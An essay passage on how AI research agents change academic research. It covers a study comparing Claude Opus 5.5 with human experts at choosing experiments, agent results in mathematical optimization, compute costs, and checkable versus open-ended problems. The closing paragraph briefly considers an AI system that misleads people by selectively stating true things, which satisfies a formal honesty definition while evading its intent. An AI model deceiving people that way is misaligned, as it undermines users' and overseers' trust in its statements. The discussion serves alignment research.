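*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the hope that people would keep the job of choosing experiments, a skill researchers call taste. It compared 24 human experts with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the model's programming skill could not explain a good result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task. Models' efficiency on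 this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If the gain carried over to the median academic project, its 11,808 GPU-hours would accomplish as much as about 27,000 do now. That would help a lab with four GPUs a lot. It would also help a company with a hundred thousand GPUs, which weakens the argument that academics can make up for a lack of compute by choosing experiments better.

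### Rented agents and company agents

AI agents can now give small labs research help that they could never have hired. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave single agents problems with no published best solution, taken from public collections. One set contained ten problems whose best answers had not been found or proved in nine years of work on commercial software. The agents ran for about 30 minutes each on average and did better than all existing software. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported similar results using 300 agents. A small group may therefore be able to match a company's recent results with a single agent.

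By then, the company has already solved the problem. A university that trained a language model two years after Google still had a useful model, but a second proof of a theorem gets much less credit than the first unless it is simpler or teaches people something. Companies can also attempt thousands of problems at once, using models they haven't released. The October results included 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. A student who picks a famous, precisely stated problem is therefore picking the kind that companies are most likely to attempt.

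If an agent cost $10 an hour, the Navier–Stokes effort, which took 880,000 agent-hours, would have cost $8.8 million. At that price, Anthropic's maximum of $50,000 in credits for a scientific project would pay for one agent working day and night for seven months, or for 10,000 agents for half an hour. The first would be a lot of help for one doctoral student. More such schemes may follow, since Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences lists access to AI among its priorities (Tao, 2026, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*).

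Academics may also become warier of discussing unfinished work, because a good idea is riskier to share when someone else can put 10,000 agents on it overnight. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies this.

In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts argues that papers should include a full methods section on how the authors used AI, just as experimental scientists describe their instruments. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders can learn little about how it found the rest.

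### Checkable and open-ended problems

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Math 2.0* (2026) that AI affected mathematics so early because a computer can check a proof, finding one requires no contact with the physical world, and there is plenty of good mathematical text to train on. AI does far worse where success is a matter of judgement, where the work depends on the real world, or where data is scarce. Tao adds that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive computation.

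Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar view of AI in general in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast anything changes.

In a small example from Rybin's experiments, an agent had to minimise a stated measure of error for an image-recognition network on its training pictures. The agent succeeded, but it had been given the wrong problem. The network classified every training picture correctly but only about 70% of new pictures, against 85% for an ordinary network.

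In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this largely on how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. *TasteVal* is some evidence for his prediction, since choosing experiments was supposed to be the open-ended part of research. But Jaffe and Sherburn could compare people with models only because they could score the results. Many research questions can't be scored this way, and models may improve more slowly on those.

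The two views lead to different choices. If the gap lasts, a student should avoid problems whose answers a computer can check and look for ones that need new definitions, judgement or an argument about what matters. If it closes within a few years, no topic will stay safe for a whole doctorate, and students would do better to work in short stages on questions whose answers would be useful whoever found them. Work that needs patients, classrooms or laboratory measurements looks reasonable either way, because even a much better AI system has to wait for an eight-week experiment to finish.

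Alignment theory includes some problems whose solutions software can check and others that need human judgement. Suppose a theorist defines an honest AI system as one that never makes a statement to which it assigns a low probability. An agent might quickly prove that a certain training method produces such systems, and Lean could confirm every step. But a system can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make, and Lean can't check whether the definition rules out that kind of dishonesty in the way the theorist intended. A university group with a few rented agents could propose many definitions and have the agents look for loopholes in each, which takes few GPUs. It is harder to recognise when a system that satisfies the definition still isn't honest, and at present that takes a person who has thought about honesty for a long time.
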